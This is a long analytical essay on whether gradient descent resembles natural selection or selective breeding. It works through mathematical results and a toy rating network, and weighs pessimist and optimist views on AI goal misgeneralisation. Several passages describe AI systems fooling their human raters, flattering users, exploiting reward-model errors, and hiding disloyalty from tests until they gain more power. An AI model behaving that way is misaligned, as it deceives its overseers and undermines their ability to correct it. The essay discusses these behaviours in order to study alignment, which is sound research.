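Others have questioned whether gradient descent is a selection process at all, since it has no pool of candidates and rejects nothing. Defenders answer that it can be seen as comparing all the possible small steps and choosing the one with the best slope. They care most that both processes search an enormous space of designs through local changes with little or no foresight. They guess, with moderate confidence, that the differences between SGD, Adam and similar methods don't affect the conclusions people want to draw from evolution.

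The critics answer that nobody can judge this until someone names the conclusions. A complete equivalence would be safe to use anywhere because every detail would match, but with a partial match, someone has to check that each new use doesn't depend on one of the differences.

Defenders mainly want to conclude that selecting for things that achieve X need not produce things that want X. This is the possibility claim, and one clear case is enough to establish it. For more specific predictions, such as how a system will generalise, defenders expect direct evidence about AI systems to outweigh the analogy. They see evolution as a reasonable starting point until that evidence is available.

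So neither the proof nor the details of noise and step size matter for the possibility claim. Those details could matter for the frequency claim, because noise may affect which of several equally rewarded goals a system acquires. For that claim, the critics are right to ask for more than a match in average direction.

### Frank's law

A broader result includes the very optimisers that critics wanted to keep apart. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, gives one formula for natural selection, SGD, Adam, Newton's method and most other learning algorithms:

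$$\Delta\bar\theta = M f + b + \xi$$

Here $\bar\theta$ is the average of the parameters or traits. The force $f$ is the slope of performance, where performance in training is the loss with its sign reversed. The metric $M$ is a matrix that rescales the force, so the same slope can cause a large change in one direction and a small change in another. The bias $b$ covers systematic changes that don't come from the current slope, and $\xi$ is noise with mean zero.

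Frank starts from the Price equation, which is an exact account of how any average changes. If variant $i$ has the trait value $\theta_i$ and makes up a share $q_i$ of the population, and primes mark the values after the change, then

$$\Delta\bar\theta = \sum_i (q_i' - q_i)\,\theta_i + \sum_i q_i'\,(\theta_i' - \theta_i)$$

The first sum is the effect of some variants becoming more common, and the second is the effect of the variants themselves changing.

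Suppose two equally common types of bird have beaks of 10 and 12 millimetres. The long-beaked type makes up 60 per cent of the next generation, but poor food makes every beak half a millimetre shorter than the parents' beaks. The average falls from 11 to 10.7 millimetres. The change in the types' shares raises it by 0.2 millimetres, and poor food lowers it by 0.5.

The +0.2 is the metric times the force. The metric is the variance of beak length, which is 1. The force is how much relative fitness rises for each extra millimetre of beak. Frank defines relative fitness as a type's new share divided by its old share, which is 0.8 for the short beaks and 1.2 for the long ones, so the force is 0.2 per millimetre. The −0.5 is the bias, and Frank adds the noise as a separate term.

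A single network has no population and so no variance. For this case Frank uses the ordinary gradient as the force and whatever rule the algorithm has for scaling its steps as the metric. The methods then fit the law like this:

| | Force | Metric | Bias | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Slope of relative fitness on traits | Variation in the population | Changes between parents and offspring | Chance |
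| SGD | Gradient | Learning rate, the same for every weight | None | Sampling of data |
| Adam | Gradient | Learning rate divided by the typical size of recent gradients | Momentum from earlier steps | Sampling of data |
| Newton's method | Gradient | Inverse of the curvature | None | None |

Frank doesn't present this as evidence that evolution and training are the same kind of process. He writes that the law "is not an empirical hypothesis" and calls it a notational partition of change. Relative fitness in the Price equation is whatever ratio of new to old shares occurred, so no observation could contradict the equation. If lightning had killed birds at random and happened to spare more of the long-beaked ones, the same calculation would describe the result equally well.

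The law also leaves some freedom in how to sort the parts. Frank divides the bias into a part related to performance and a part independent of it. He puts momentum in the independent part for the older momentum method that Adam builds on, but in the performance-related part for Adam itself. Both choices give the correct update, as one would expect from a notation.

Frank values the law because it makes methods easier to compare, and the comparison can also reveal differences. Engineers choose the metric when they choose a training method, whereas evolution has to work with whatever variation the population has. Strong selection uses up variation in the direction it favours, so progress in that direction slows until mutation or some other process restores it. CMA-ES, an optimiser that imitates evolution by testing a cloud of candidates around its current best guess, avoids this problem by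 keeping the cloud wide enough.

### Selection as an exact gradient flow

Another result says more than Frank's law and needs no limit of small mutations. It concerns the shares of different variants in a population, and it assumes that the population is infinitely large and that no mutations occur. If variant $i$ has share $p_i$ and a fixed growth rate $f_i$, and $\bar f$ is the average growth rate, then selection changes the shares according to the replicator equation:

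$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i\,(f_i - \bar f)$$

Variants that grow faster than the average gain share, and the rest lose it. This turns out to be exactly steepest ascent on average fitness, provided that distance is measured in a particular way. The Fisher-Rao metric gives a small change in the shares a squared length of

$$\sum_i \frac{(dp_i)^2}{p_i}$$

so a change of one percentage point counts as small for a common variant and large for a rare one. Among all changes of the same length by this measure, the replicator equation picks the one that raises average fitness most. Steepest ascent in continuous time is called a gradient flow.

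The choice of distance changes which variants gain share. Suppose three variants have shares of 98, 1 and 1 per cent and growth rates of 1, 2 and 3. With ordinary distance, steepest ascent would take share from the first variant, give it all to the third and leave the second unchanged. Under the replicator equation, the second and third shares both grow, at relative rates of 0.97 and 1.97, because both variants' growth rates exceed the average of 1.03. With ordinary distance, a variant could also rise from a share of zero, which is impossible under selection because an absent variant leaves no offspring.

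Mathematicians have long known this result for a finite list of variants. Pathiraja and Wacker (2024), in *Connections between sequential Bayesian inference and evolutionary dynamics*, extend it to traits that vary continuously. They also state it for cases where an organism's fitness depends on the organisms around it, provided that any two organisms affect each other's fitness equally.

Without this condition, selection can lower average fitness, as the standard hawk-dove game shows. Suppose two doves share food and get 1 each, a hawk takes 2 from a dove and leaves it nothing, and two hawks injure each other and get −1 each. In a population of doves, the average payoff is 1. If a few hawks appear, they do better than the doves and spread until they make up half the population, and the average payoff falls to 0.5. Selection therefore can't have been performing gradient ascent on average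 fitness.

In machine learning, the exact counterpart of the replicator equation is Bayesian updating, which starts with a probability for each hypothesis and raises the probability of those that predicted the data well. Pathiraja and Wacker show that these probabilities follow the same equation as the shares of variants, with fitness replaced by the logarithm of how well a hypothesis predicted the data. SGD instead changes the parameters of one network, rather than shifting weight among many candidates.

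### Three kinds of correspondence

These results are of different kinds, and they support different inferences from evolution to AI training.

Frank's law is a mathematical identity that holds for any change, whatever its cause. Researchers can use it to bring useful questions from one field to the other, such as what corresponds to variation when engineers train a network. But it doesn't justify transferring a prediction about goals, because it would hold both for a training run that produced an honest AI system and for one that produced a deceptive system.

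The Fisher-Rao result describes an exact gradient flow, and its theorems apply to any process that obeys the replicator equation. One is that average fitness rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness, so selection has no effect when all variants are equally fit. Likewise, a Bayesian learner whose hypotheses all predict the data equally well learns nothing from the data. But these theorems don't apply directly to SGD, because a single network is not a population of variants whose shares can change.

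The amoeba model, the Moran model and the proofs by Whitelam and colleagues give limit equivalences, which are less exact but do apply to the training of a single network. Under a limit equivalence, facts about the average effect of many small steps can carry over between evolution and training. For example, neither process looks ahead, and neither favours a change that leaves the score unchanged. But which of several equally rewarded goals emerges depends on other things, such as the starting point and the noise, and a limit equivalence doesn't show that evolution and training are alike in those.

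## The pessimists' use: both processes reward behaviour and leave goals open

If two designs behave identically during selection or training, neither process can favour one over the other. An ancestor who fed her children out of love left as many descendants as she would have if she had fed them to spread her genes. Pessimists about AI base their arguments on cases like this and the maze with red doors, in which different goals earn the same score.

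### Achieving X without wanting it

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a language model can predict what people say about betraying a friend without caring about friends, just as a sober person can predict what a drunk will say. Training rewards the prediction, and caring is only one of the things that could produce it.

If the loss doesn't determine a model's goal, the usual candidate for what does is the inductive biases of machine learning, which are tendencies to find some solutions rather than others that score equally well. Evan Hubinger, the first author of the paper on mesa-optimizers, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the loss constrains how a model behaves, while these biases may push its internals in one direction or another. Engineers choose the loss, but they understand the biases much less well.

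In an early essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky offered an explanation of why humans don't care purely about inclusive genetic fitness. Creatures that did would eat because they had worked out that reproduction requires food, and they would never bother with sex that involved birth control. They would seem to reproduce more successfully than humans, but a mind that reasons so well about consequences is hard to build, and hunger and lust lead humans to eat and reproduce without such reasoning.

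That explanation may not carry over to AI. A model trained on human writing can have a fairly good idea of what its developers want, whereas no early animal had a concept of genes. Pessimists answer that understanding a goal is different from having it, which was the point of the drinking example. They may be right, but then their reason for expecting a gap in AI differs from the one Yudkowsky gave for the gap in humans.

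The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* rejects what he calls the "naïve mirroring expectation", the assumption that training on a reward produces a system that pursues that reward. He adds that good results during training are little comfort, because our ancestors would also have seemed to be doing well at maximising their genetic fitness. The optimist agrees that the mirroring expectation is dumb, but she thinks aliens watching our ancestors could have predicted that civilised humans would care about sex, sugar and fun. Both therefore accept that unintended goals can occur, but they disagree about whether anyone can foresee them.

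### What the mathematics contributes

In the limit where the two processes are equivalent, both move along the gradient on average. That is much more specific than local search, so the equivalence is a fair answer to some critics who have said that the processes share little beyond local search and some randomness. It also makes the pessimists' premise precise, since on average neither process moves in a direction that leaves the score unchanged.

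In the online discussion *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?*, Oliver Sourbut, who defends the equivalence, called the comparison "generally a very excellent analogy" but one "worth using carefully and sparingly". He thinks people originally brought up evolution to support the possibility claim, which he considers obviously true, though apparently not everyone accepts it without an example.

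The defenders say the proof only somewhat strengthens this conclusion, which they never thought needed strengthening. They still use evolution as their prior, or starting estimate, for broad questions about trained systems, and Sourbut doubts that there is enough specific evidence yet to replace it.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't rest their case on a theorem either. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defence of their book, reproduces a reviewer's list of the book's eight central points. The relevant point is that AI systems trained for general competence will develop their own goals as a side effect, and that their architecture and training environment will shape those goals. No mathematical equivalence appears in any of the eight.

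A very strong equivalence would damage part of the pessimists' case. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors for looking like good friends, and being a good friend is one way to look like one. Yudkowsky and Soares think that evolution often produced real friendship because it had only a small genome to work with, and that gradient descent has many other ways to produce the same appearance because it can store enormous numbers of conversational patterns. If the two processes produced the same results, training might produce real friendship too. Their argument therefore needs the processes to be similar enough that goals diverge from the objective in both, but different enough that AI systems don't end up with human goals.

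That is consistent, and they are open about it. They warn against general comparisons between AI and biology, such as the idea that a language model of early 2023 was at the lizard or insect stage, but allow narrow comparisons as an aid to intuition.

### Two features that always agree

A small example shows how training can leave a goal open. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers.

Suppose a network rates answers to questions using two inputs, one for how accurate an answer is and one for how confident it sounds. The engineers want it to reward accuracy, but in their training examples every accurate answer also sounds confident, and every inaccurate answer sounds unsure. An accurate answer therefore gives an accuracy input of 1 and a confidence input of $k$, where $k$ is the scale of the confidence signal relative to accuracy. An inaccurate answer gives 0 for both.

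The network multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. The right rating is 1 for an accurate answer and 0 for an inaccurate one. Inaccurate answers get 0 whatever the weights are, so training depends only on the accurate ones, whose loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{2}(w_a + k w_c - 1)^2$$

Here $w_a$ is the weight on accuracy and $w_c$ is the weight on confidence. The loss is zero whenever $w_a + k w_c = 1$. This single equation has two unknowns, so infinitely many pairs of weights solve it.

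Gradient descent nevertheless arrives at a particular pair. The slopes are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_a} = w_a + k w_c - 1 \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_c} = k\,(w_a + k w_c - 1)$$

so the confidence weight always moves $k$ times as far as the accuracy weight. If both start at zero, $w_c$ equals $k w_a$ throughout training. Putting this into $w_a + k w_c = 1$ gives $w_a = 1/(1+k^2)$. An accurate answer's rating of 1 then divides into two shares:

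$$\text{accuracy: } \frac{1}{1+k^2} \qquad\qquad \text{confidence: } \frac{k^2}{1+k^2}$$

The scale appears squared because a stronger signal both makes its weight grow faster and gives each unit of that weight more effect on the rating.

With $k = 3$ and a step size of 0.05, the first step moves the weights to 0.05 and 0.15 and raises the rating of an accurate answer from 0 to 0.5. Each later step halves the remaining error, and the weights settle at 0.1 and 0.3. The table compares this network with one trained on a weak confidence signal.

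| | $k = 3$ | $k = 1/3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on accuracy | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Weight on confidence | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Loss on the training examples | 0 | 0 |
| Rating of an accurate answer that sounds unsure | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Rating of an inaccurate answer that sounds confident | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Both networks fit the training examples perfectly, so the loss doesn't distinguish between them. But the first network scores a confident falsehood much higher than a hesitant truth, while the second scores the truth higher by the same margin.

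Selection with small mutations of equal size in every direction gives the same shares on average. It follows the same gradient from the same starting point, and because this loss is a simple bowl that is flat in one direction, the average stays on the gradient path even after separate runs spread out. So in this example, the limit equivalence applies to the tendency to favour one proxy as well as to the possibility of a gap.

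That agreement depends on details that defenders of the equivalence regard as minor. Adam rescales steps, which cancels the advantage of the stronger signal, so the two weights grow at the same speed. With $k = 3$, accuracy's share is then 0.25 instead of 0.1. Uneven mutations can reverse the result. If mutations to the accuracy weight are nine times as large as those to the confidence weight, the accuracy weight's step size is 81 times as large, and accuracy's share is 0.9 with the same $k$.

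The result depends just as much on the starting weights. A network that begins with an accuracy weight of 1 and a confidence weight of 0 has zero loss, so gradient descent does not change it, whatever the value of $k$.

### What mutation adds to the example

So far the example has dealt only with averages, but a single run of mutation and selection can end somewhere quite different. With $k = 3$, raising the accuracy weight by 0.3 and lowering the confidence weight by 0.1 leaves every training rating unchanged, because $0.3 - 3 \times 0.1 = 0$. Gradient descent never moves in that direction. SGD doesn't either, because its noise comes from the data, as the critics point out, and every accurate answer pushes the two weights in the same ratio.

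Mutation does move in that direction, and selection does nothing to stop it. Take the Metropolis rule with $\sigma = 0.01$ and $\beta = 100$. Once the loss is low, the procedure keeps about nine mutations in ten. Random steps add up with the square root of their number, so after 10,000 steps the typical distance along the flat direction is about

$$0.01 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 1$$

or slightly less once the rejected mutations are taken out. The loss meanwhile hovers around 0.005, so the network still looks nearly perfect on its training examples.

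A distance of 1 is very large in this example. Accuracy's share still averages 0.1, but its standard deviation across runs is about 0.9. In roughly a third of runs, accuracy counts for more than confidence. In nearly half, the accuracy weight is negative, so accuracy lowers an answer's score and an oversized confidence weight makes up the difference.

If the procedure accepted only mutations that didn't raise the loss, the wandering would almost stop once the loss got close to zero, because nearly every mutation would then overshoot. Even so, two processes with the same average path can differ enormously in how far individual results stray from it. Humans are a single outcome of evolution, so they would be weak evidence of which proxy a network trained by SGD will adopt, even if the average paths matched perfectly.

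### From a gap to a catastrophe

The possibility of a gap between objective and goal carries over from evolution to training, because both processes leave open whatever the score leaves open. The direction of the gap is a separate matter. In the example it depends on $k$, the starting weights and how each process scales its steps, and someone who knew all these could predict it. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* relies on predictions of roughly this kind. They are much harder to make for real networks, which have billions of weights and no labelled inputs for accuracy and confidence. Facts about human ancestors don't make them easier, because the missing knowledge is about networks.

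The size of the failure depends on how far the two features diverge after training. If accurate answers start to sound 10 per cent less confident, the $k = 3$ network rates them 0.91 instead of 1, and hardly anyone would notice. If confident falsehoods become common, the network will be badly wrong most of the time. Soares's junk-food example on Clearer Thinking is similar, since food technology separated sweetness from nutrition. Whether AI systems will separate their own proxies from what their developers want to the same extent depends on the world they will act in.

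The two-feature example also contains no goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization* separates the question of when training produces an optimiser from that of what objective the optimiser will have, and the rating network is not an optimiser. Its ratings would matter for goals only if another system used them to choose its actions. For example, an agent that always gave the highest-rated answer would seek out confident-sounding answers. The argument about goals therefore needs a reason to expect trained systems to contain something that pursues goals, and the example doesn't provide one.

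Here too, the conclusion that AI is dangerous needs further premises. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares claims that humans regularly trade genetic fitness off against other things, which he hopes is uncontroversial. He expects people to dispute a stronger claim, that the future would not be particularly good if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way that human values include genetic fitness. He adds a third claim, that AI systems won't by default leave humanity a significant share of the universe out of niceness.

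The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* argues that if a survivable future requires getting 100 bits of information into an AI's goals, the target is about one part in $10^{30}$ of the possibilities, so modest progress at making AI systems behave in human-like ways hardly helps. The optimist suspects that the target is much larger, and compares the problem to reconstructing a lost Shakespeare play, where a plausible approximation might be worth nearly as much as the original. The limit equivalence describes only how a process moves, so it has no bearing on their disagreement about how much precision a good future needs.

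### Thomas Kwa's list

Evolution would be a better guide to these harder questions if it had a good record of explaining other facts about machine learning. Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, made a list of such facts in *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* He posted it under *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), an essay that Soares published under his username, So8res, and that describes modern AI engineering as training enormous networks on enormous amounts of data without comprehending minds. These are some of Kwa's firmer parallels:

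| Machine learning | Evolution |
|---|---|
| A model can fit its training data so closely that it does badly on other data | A species can fit its niche so closely that it does badly elsewhere |
| A network trained on a second task often loses the circuits for the first | A species in a new environment often loses structures that it no longer uses |
| There is a broad best range for the learning rate | There is a broad best range for the mutation rate |
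| Inputs designed to fool a network usually exist | Chemicals that poison or sterilise an organism usually exist |
| Training on such inputs makes a network more robust but generally worse overall | Antibiotic-resistant bacteria lose out to ordinary ones where there are no antibiotics |

Kwa marked a second group of parallels as more tenuous. One compares grokking, in which a network abruptly starts to generalise after a long period of only memorising, with evolution's long quiet periods and sudden bursts of change. Another, which Kwa qualified with a "maybe", compares the evolution of brains with the finding that language models can learn from the text in their prompts by something like gradient descent. This second parallel is the closest on the list to the argument from evolution, because it concerns optimisers that arise inside the thing a process is shaping. The firm parallels concern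 performance, which pessimists say can be excellent even when the goal is wrong.

In the same discussion, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn objected that fitting an analogy to known facts is weak evidence that it can predict new ones. He knew of no advance in deep learning that evolution had inspired, while the brain had inspired several, including convolutional networks, which process images. He granted that evolution is a better comparison than a car or a rock for someone who knows nothing about deep learning, but said that a fairly small amount of direct knowledge would make the comparison useless. He also thought that different things are simple for the two processes. A mutation can easily set off an immensely long chain of steps in the body, whereas a network has to reach its solution in a short chain of steps, so intuitions from evolution about what training will find are likely to mislead.

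One exchange came close to testing this. 1a3orn pointed out that learning rates usually work best when they fall during training, and said he knew of nothing similar in evolution. A reply noted that more complex organisms generally have lower mutation rates per letter of DNA, so a clever person might have predicted falling learning rates for models that grow more complex as they train. But this explanation was offered after the result was known, and it isn't needed. Standard theory already recommends a falling rate for SGD on a simple model of fixed complexity, because smaller steps average out the noise.

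The defence of the list was that some of the parallels may be real and may point to others. It was also that counting the inventions evolution inspired understates its usefulness, since researchers can publish a new architecture but not a general observation. Both points are reasonable, and they support using evolution as a source of hypotheses that researchers then have to test on networks.

### Whether the argument needs evolution

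The two-feature example depends on the fact that one equation can't determine two unknowns, which requires no biology. Natural selection was introduced only afterwards, to show that it would give the same average answer.

A commenter under the essay *The Evolution Argument Sucks* states the general version of the argument without mentioning biology. Optimising something with very many parameters for low loss doesn't reveal how it achieves that loss, so nobody can make strong inferences about how it will behave in unfamiliar situations without studying it further. The commenter treats evolution as one piece of evidence for this argument, perhaps the central one, rather than as an argument in itself. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts only the possibility claim, and treats it as about as much as anyone can get out of evolution.

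Some pessimists already use evolution in this limited way. Thinking about it helps them notice features of training that make unwanted goals more likely, and they are then happy to drop it and discuss training directly. They don't claim that AI systems will be misaligned because humans are. Critics reply that if the causes differ, a comparison can just as easily draw attention to the wrong features.

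Unlike the toy network, humans can understand the objective that shaped them, yet their goals can still differ from it. People who have read all about genetic fitness still use contraception. This is some evidence against the hope that a sufficiently intelligent AI would work out what its training was for and adopt that as its goal. But it is only one case, and it doesn't show what gap between objective and goals would result from a different update rule and different data.

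*The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that even this contribution is mostly out of date. On this view, evolution was a reasonable guide to AI in 2005, before there were AI systems to examine, but isn't one now. Similarly, someone estimating the casualties of a future war might sensibly start from the fact that most wars have killed or wounded fewer than a million people. They shouldn't estimate casualties in Ukraine that way, because even poor direct reports are much better evidence than an average over all wars.

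The comparison with the war works for systems that researchers can already test. Pessimists worry mostly about more capable systems, which nobody has direct evidence about yet. Today's networks still seem a better source of evidence than hominids, since future AI systems will probably resemble them more closely. But using that evidence means extrapolating from how a system behaves in testing to how it would behave with more power, and the two sides disagree about how much those would differ.

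Another participant in the discussion of Kwa's list asked what would happen to the analogy if generalisation depended less on gradient descent than on how a network's parameters map onto its behaviour. In the two-feature example, the strength of the confidence signal, $k$, is part of that mapping. Changing $k$ from 3 to 1/3 reversed the result, while replacing gradient descent with selection left the average result the same. If real networks are like this, a proof that the two update rules match covers the part of the process that matters less for generalisation.

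## The optimists' use: training resembles breeding more than wild evolution

Optimists can accept that gradient descent resembles selection and still object to using wild evolution as the precedent for AI training. Nobody chose which of our ancestors would reproduce or checked whether they were turning out as intended. Dog breeders do make these choices and checks, and AI developers similarly select and check their models.

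Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the training of AI systems on human feedback, makes this argument in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He calls natural selection a relatively weak analogy for training, mainly because people can deliberately shape training. If humans were bred for friendliness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), he thinks they would quite likely have both traits across the whole range of behaviour that people show today. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the breeding programme carefully, he thinks it would "plausibly break down at a level very far beyond current human abilities". He therefore draws a more tentative conclusion than Eliezer Yudkowsky's, not the opposite one.

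A breeder controls the animals' surroundings as well as their mating. Our ancestors never came across ice cream, so selection could not act against a taste for it. Pope uses this example in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* and contrasts it with AI training, where developers can penalise behaviour they don't want. They can also build test situations in which the intended goal and a likely proxy lead to different actions, or in which the system appears to be unobserved. Human evolution included no such precautions, so on this view it resembles a training run in which nobody tried to keep the system from learning the wrong goal.

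The rating network with two features shows how much the choice of examples can achieve. With a confidence signal three times as strong as the accuracy signal, it learned to rate a confident falsehood at 0.9. Suppose the engineers now replace one in a hundred of the accurate, confident answers with a confident falsehood, whose correct rating is 0. The loss becomes

$$L = \frac{0.99}{2}(w_a + 3w_c - 1)^2 + \frac{0.01}{2}(3w_c)^2$$

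Only one pair of weights brings this to zero, $w_a = 1$ and $w_c = 0$, and gradient descent approaches it from any starting point. With the same step size of 0.05, the weights first move close to their old values, and halving the network's rating of confident falsehoods then takes about 1,550 more steps. If one example in ten is a confident falsehood, it takes about 170. Selection with small mutations follows the same path on average, so a breeder could correct the fault in the same way.

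The engineers do have to suspect that confidence is the problem. If every accurate answer in training is long and every false one is short, the new examples don't separate accuracy from length. If the two signals are equally strong and their weights start at zero, training would weight them equally, and a short accurate answer would score 0.5.

### The evidence from dogs

People who favour the breeding comparison usually cite dogs. They say that, compared with wolves, dogs have smaller adrenal glands, lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and a strong release of oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, when they see a human face. They add that many breeds rarely attack people unprovoked, and that the exceptions are mostly breeds that people selected for aggression.

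The evidence from dogs is more mixed. Miho Nagasawa and colleagues reported in 2015 that long mutual gazes raised oxytocin in both dogs and their owners, and that wolves raised by people showed no such effect, but the study included few wolves. Breed is also a poor guide to an individual dog's temperament. Kathleen Morrill and colleagues reported in 2022, from a survey of the owners of more than 18,000 dogs, that breed explained only about 9 per cent of the differences in behaviour between individuals.

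It is also unclear how far people bred the first dogs on purpose. Wolves that were less afraid of people may have found more food around human camps, which would make early domestication a case of natural selection. Most modern breeds are less than 200 years old.

Foxes are a cleaner case. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began an experiment with farmed silver foxes, choosing parents by how tamely they reacted to people. About 40 years later, most foxes in the line sought out human company, and their cortisol levels were well below those of ordinary farmed foxes. Deliberate selection can therefore make animals friendlier towards humans quickly. It is harder to show that breeders can set an animal's temperament precisely.

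### What breeders cannot see

Breeders select on what they can observe, and other traits may change unintentionally. Pugs and bulldogs were bred for flat faces and ended up with breathing problems as well. Pessimists also cite the tiger, whose coat looks bright orange to humans. Its prey distinguish orange from green poorly, so natural selection could hide the tiger from them while leaving it conspicuous to animals with better colour vision. A developer's tests may similarly miss unwanted traits in a model.

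Christiano's list includes the related worry that people who score an AI system's actions will make errors, and that the system will eventually learn those errors instead of the intended behaviour. It can then score as well by fooling the scorer as by doing the job. Dog breeders have seldom had this problem, because a puppy can't work out what the breeder is looking for and fake it.

A dog breeder also starts with a social mammal whose drives are already familiar, and a few generations can change it only so much. A network starts with random weights, so the possible results are far more varied. Optimists reply that developers have better tools than breeders, since they can specify the right output for billions of inputs. Training can produce a network that writes fluent English, an ability nobody could breed into a dog.

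The most serious difference is that dogs never became cleverer than their breeders. A breeder can see that a dog bites and stop breeding from it. Developers might not get that chance with an AI system that understood its situation better than they did. Christiano partly answers this by saying that no foreseeable way of building AI requires a sudden jump from low to high intelligence. Developers can keep training a system as it gradually improves, perhaps with the help of the version just before it. That helps if each version is reliable enough to supervise the next. Dog breeding provides no evidence on this point, because humans do all the supervising.

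Even a successful breeding programme might not produce something that is safe with great power. Proponents of the comparison acknowledge this in the case of dogs. A superintelligent dog might love its owners and still replace them with owners who were always home and free to walk it. It might also fill the world with contented dogs and leave little room for people. The proponents suggest continuing to breed for deeper loyalty to human interests as intelligence rises, which is sensible, though no one has tried it.

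### Is gradient descent more dependable than breeding?

The equivalence itself can be turned into an argument for optimism. If every step follows the gradient of an objective that developers chose, training is a dependable way to get the behaviour they chose. For a small step,

$$L(\theta - \eta\nabla L) \approx L(\theta) - \eta\,|\nabla L|^2$$

and the last term can't be negative, so a small enough step never makes the loss worse. In the example with the loss $(w-3)^2$, the formula predicts a fall of 3.6 on the first step, and the actual fall is 3.24. Mutation and selection offer this only on average.

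Training should therefore be more exact than breeding, and results from the rating network support this. With confident falsehoods kept at one per hundred examples, runs trained by the Metropolis rule with $\beta = 100$ never settle. After enough steps, the rating of a confident falsehood averages 0, the correct value, but a typical run misses by about 1, the full difference between a perfect answer and a worthless one. Making selection a hundred times as strict reduces the typical miss to about 0.1. SGD settles on a rating of 0 because the correct weights fit every example, which makes its noise die away.

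Optimists see a further advantage in what a trained network can represent. A language model can describe an idea like "what people want from a companion" at length, whereas a dog's genome can't encode it. Training can also connect such ideas to behaviour. For example, developers can train a model to recognise that a distressed user holds an irrational belief, and to question the belief gently. When a model flatters the user instead, optimists say this is because developers also rewarded it for being pleasant to talk to. In their view, training produced the behaviour that developers rewarded, and the mistake was in what they chose to reward.

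Training also seems less erratic than a pessimist might expect. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a powerful AI's preferences might be chaotic enough to differ with each training run. But Draxler and colleagues showed in 2018 that paths of low loss can connect networks from separate runs, and Moschella and colleagues found in 2022 that networks trained on different data often form representations so similar that one network can reuse another's. These results are indirect evidence against chaotic preferences, since neither study measured preferences.

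However, a predictable result can still be the wrong one. Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that image classifiers often rely on faint patterns that people don't notice but that predict the correct label. These patterns were real features of the data, but not the ones the designers meant the classifiers to learn.

One participant in *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* claimed that whoever controls the training data can directly shape the circuits in a model's "brain". A defender of the equivalence called this much too strong. When training on human feedback, for example, developers usually train a second network to predict people's ratings and use its predictions as the reward. Training then reliably teaches the model to exploit the second network's errors.

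More fundamentally, the guarantee covers only the training distribution, the range of situations from which the training examples come. The $L$ in the formula is the loss on those examples, so a step that lowers it may raise the loss in other situations without the formula showing the increase.

Developers can widen the training distribution, but some situations are very hard to include. A ruler might want to know whether a general would seize power if he commanded the whole army. Giving him one battalion reveals little, since a disloyal general would wait for a better chance. Staging a fake opportunity works only if he believes it is real. Pessimists think that tests of a very capable AI will run into both problems. Optimists can reasonably answer that developers may detect disloyalty earlier, in weaker systems that are worse at hiding it, and Christiano argues that researchers can study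 deceptive behaviour in advance. How dependable an AI is would then depend on how well the tests anticipate later situations, which the smoothness of gradient descent's path doesn't determine.

### An analogy that predicts little else

1a3orn raised a different objection in the same discussion, that evolution had never helped him predict how any version of SGD works. For example, the analogy to evolution doesn't distinguish Adam from AdamW, a variant that also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, independently of the gradient. He asked why anyone should trust the analogy as a reason to expect doom if it explains nothing else about neural networks.

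Christiano applies a similar standard to Yudkowsky's intuitions in general. If the past 20 years support them, they should yield better forecasts than other people's, and he offers to make competing predictions. Without such forecasts, he thinks readers should doubt that the intuitions rest on much evidence. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* should be full of evidence for the claim in its title but isn't. They wrote this on the website of Mechanize, an AI company, in answer to critics who say its work will destroy the world, so they are hardly neutral. Even if their complaint is entirely fair, it doesn't show that AI is safe.

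The analogy is hard to evaluate partly because people don't state precise enough predictions to test, as happened on both sides of one exchange. A defender of the analogy had said that both processes can get stuck at a mediocre solution unless the step size or mutation rate goes up. 1a3orn asked whether this implied that a learning rate that rises and falls would beat one that only falls, which as far as he knew was false. A commenter then cited a proof that periodically varying the step size makes gradient descent converge faster on a class of well-behaved problems, but remembered the proof as using a constant step size for comparison, not a falling one.

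The pessimists' best reply is that a coarse analogy need not predict fine details. An insurer who knows that a driver is 19 can better estimate the chance of an accident, but not where it would happen. One commenter conceded the point about AdamW but said that thinking of training as selection helps explain how deep learning differs from, say, linear regression, which fits a straight line. Both selection and deep learning produce complicated structures that nobody designed. The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* grants that one could write many dissertations on making optimisers more efficient, but he says we still wouldn't know from this what program the updates are building inside the network. He considers the differences between gradient descent and natural selection irrelevant to the lessons he draws.

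That reply is fair as long as the conclusions are rough too. An insurer who knows only a driver's age can't say that a crash is nearly certain. Fine details also affect which proxy a system learns, as switching to Adam did in the two-feature example. A rough prior can justify expecting some gap, but not much confidence about what kind of gap it will be or how bad.

The predictive-record objection also applies to the optimists' own comparison. Dog breeding doesn't distinguish Adam from AdamW either.

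### Counting the successes and the failures

Breeding and wild evolution use the same update rule and adjust the same thing. They differ mainly in who or what sets the objective and the environment:

| | Wild evolution | Selective breeding | Training a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update rule | Mutation, inheritance and unequal reproduction | The same | SGD |
| Objective | Inclusive genetic fitness | Traits that the breeder wants | A loss that developers choose |
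| Thing adjusted | A genome | A genome | Every weight in the network |
| Environment | Whatever the organisms encounter | Largely the breeder's choice | Text and exercises that developers choose |
| Starting point | Earlier species | A familiar animal | Random weights |

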